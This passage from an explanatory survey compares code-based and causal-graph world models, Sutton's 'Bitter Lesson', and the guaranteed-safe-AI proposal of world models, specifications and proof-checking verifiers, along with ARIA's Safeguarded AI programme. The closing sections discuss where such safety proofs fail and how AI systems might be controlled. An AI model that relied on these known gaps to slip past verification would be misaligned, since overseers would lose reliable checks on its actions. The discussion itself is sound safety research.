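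*Code as Worlds*, also from August 2026, starts from real footage. As *BWM-Forge* (2026) summarises it, the method proposes mechanisms from a video, builds a program that runs them, and revises the program where simulation and video differ. But *4DCodeBench* (2026) points out that the video pipeline in *Code as Worlds* fits the paths objects took without inferring the physics that produced them. Such a program can replay a sliding box exactly, but it has no basis for predicting how far a heavier box would slide.

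Code can therefore run without producing a physically coherent world. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) found large gaps between leading models' ability to write working code and their ability to build coherent worlds with it. Some programs also don't contain a world model. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), coding agents wrote programs that draw the answers to visual tasks, and they beat the strongest video model, even though its developers had trained it on the same kinds of task. Some of the programs computed the answer from the image. In other cases the agent worked out the answer first and the program only drew it, so reading the program would not explain the prediction.

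### Whether a better graph makes a better model

The removal test on the three bodies covers one graph module on one benchmark. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, examined the same question across 1,240 trained models. Small groups of simulated agents had to open two doors in order, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a corridor that was too narrow. Ghosh recorded experts doing these tasks and mixed in random actions:

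chance of an action = (1 − σ) × expert's chance + σ × random chance

The recordings contain only expert behaviour at σ = 0 and almost entirely random behaviour near σ = 1. A standard algorithm then inferred a causal graph from each set of recordings. Most of the models used this graph to weight their inputs, but one design received no graph.

Ghosh tested the models on agents that behaved very differently from the experts. Models with more accurate graphs also tended to predict better, with a correlation of +0.62 between graph error and prediction error. But among models trained with the same σ, the correlation was about zero, so the overall correlation doesn't show that accurate graphs produce accurate predictions.

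An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two models trained on nearly pure expert data have graph errors of 0.7 and 0.9, and both have a prediction error of 0.50. Two others, trained on nearly random data, have graph errors of 0.1 and 0.3, and both have a prediction error of 0.05. Across all four models, better graphs go with better predictions because more random training data improves both. Within each pair, the model with the better graph predicts no better than the other.

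Randomness helps because a random action, unlike the braking in the drivers' log, has no hidden reason behind it.

The model without a graph serves as a control. Its errors also fell as σ rose, and it predicted as well as the main graph-based model when both trained on the same data. It never received a graph, so an accurate graph cannot explain its improvement. Its predictions would still improve together with the accuracy of the graph that the algorithm inferred from its training data.

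Graphs are still relevant. Those inferred at any one value of σ may have been too similar for their differences to matter. When Ghosh corrupted the graphs, the median error rose in all six groups of environments, by factors of 1.16 to 17.9. A wrong graph is worse than no graph. An accurate graph can make up for observations that a model lacks. In a stretched version of the two-door room, where agents saw only part of their surroundings, the main graph-based model had about half the error (0.53 times) of the model without a graph.

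Training on random actions did not prepare the models for rearranged rooms. A typical model's error in a rearranged room was 1.9 times its error in the original room at σ = 0.01, and 5.3 times at σ = 0.99. Part of this increase may arise because models trained on more random data have a lower error in the original room, which raises the ratio. The ratio rose for designs with and without graphs, so the graph did not solve the problem.

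### Sutton's argument for scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case against building knowledge into models in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods based on search and learning overtook those systems as computers became faster. Sutton concluded that researchers should build methods that can discover the complexity of the world, instead of building in what people have discovered. On this view, object slots and causal graphs help only temporarily.

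The opinion paper *How Can Causal AI Benefit World Models?* takes the opposite position. It argues that world models need causal principles to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from less data and reason deeply. The best argument for this position is the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that collecting more passive recordings cannot answer the causal questions such recordings leave open.

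But the theorem requires assumptions or interventions, and the assumptions need not be built into the network's design. In Ghosh's results, random actions improved models with and without graphs, which favours interventions. This fits Sutton's preference for learning, provided the learner can act rather than just receive more recordings. The ARC-AGI-3 games also support general methods, because language models worked out the rules by playing, without a causal graph from the designers.

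Scale has done less for video generators, whose larger versions barely improved on FlipTest. Researchers also had to restrict the orbit network to two past positions before it represented force precisely. Built-in structure has so far helped most where computing time or information is limited. Cheaper computing tends to erode advantages like Causal-JEPA's faster planning, as Sutton would expect. A graph's benefit to agents that see only part of a room may last longer, because faster computers don't supply the missing information.

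World models in code are as explicit as any hand-built model, but a general-purpose language model writes them. They therefore mostly avoid Sutton's objection, which was to people supplying the content. The success of coding agents thus supports both large-scale learning and explicit structure. *Solve Vision with Code* adds that the agents' current lead does not prove any limit on what video models can learn.

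Sutton's argument is also about performance, and it gives no reason to think that people will be able to understand what a large network has discovered. Someone responsible for a dangerous machine might accept a less accurate model if they can check it.

### What a readable model would let people prove

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious use for such a model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

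- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it does not. Other people can check the proof.

Suppose a robot tidies tables and the specification is that no box may fall. Using the rule about the centre of mass, the verifier could prove that the specification holds for every plan that keeps the combined centre of mass inside the edge. The proof would cover all the positions and weights in the model, including untested ones, whereas test scores cover only the cases in the test. People could also read the rule and the specification and object to either before the robot moved anything.

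The main objection is that a proof covers only what the world model includes. Suppose the verifier had used the earlier rule, which uses only the position of the box's centre. The robot leaves a 1 kg box with its centre 2 cm inside the edge, and the verifier proves that the box is safe. Someone then puts a 1 kg book on the overhanging part, centred 5 cm past the edge. The combined centre of mass is now 1.5 cm past the edge, so the box falls even though every step of the proof was correct.

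A more cautious model can cover more cases, but it restricts the robot more. If the model allows for a book of up to 2 kg centred anywhere on the box, the robot may let a 20 cm box stick out by at most 3.3 cm, instead of nearly 10 cm. The proof still does not cover heavier objects, such as a 3 kg cat. A system could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe routine when they disagree. That works when a warehouse slowly gets too hot, but it is too late when a box is already falling.

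The proof also assumes that the present state is known, but a robot has to estimate that state from its cameras. If the estimated position of a box is off by 3 cm, the proof doesn't guarantee safety. FlipTest's coding agent predicted almost perfectly once it had measured a scene, but the measuring was slow.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the idea into practice in a programme that Dalrymple initially led. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the original budget as £59 million. One strand was to build a language and platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A machine-learning strand was to develop AI that could do this work.

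In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the second phase of the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Leading AI models were improving so fast that the programme's staff expected many of the necessary abilities to emerge without a dedicated team. They also thought they would probably have selected no applicant. The agency moved the effort to the tools.

In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported Dalrymple's view that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time". He said the next best thing is to control the systems and limit the damage.

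Nora Ammann now directs the programme. According to ARIA, it was revised in May 2026 and now aims to give AI-generated code, control systems and models "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". The first applications are likely to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

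The objection about incomplete models is weaker for software, because a programming language already defines what each instruction does. That definition provides much of the world model, although it omits hardware faults and user errors. ARIA also names energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible demonstrations, but these would require someone to model the weather, suppliers and patients, respectively.
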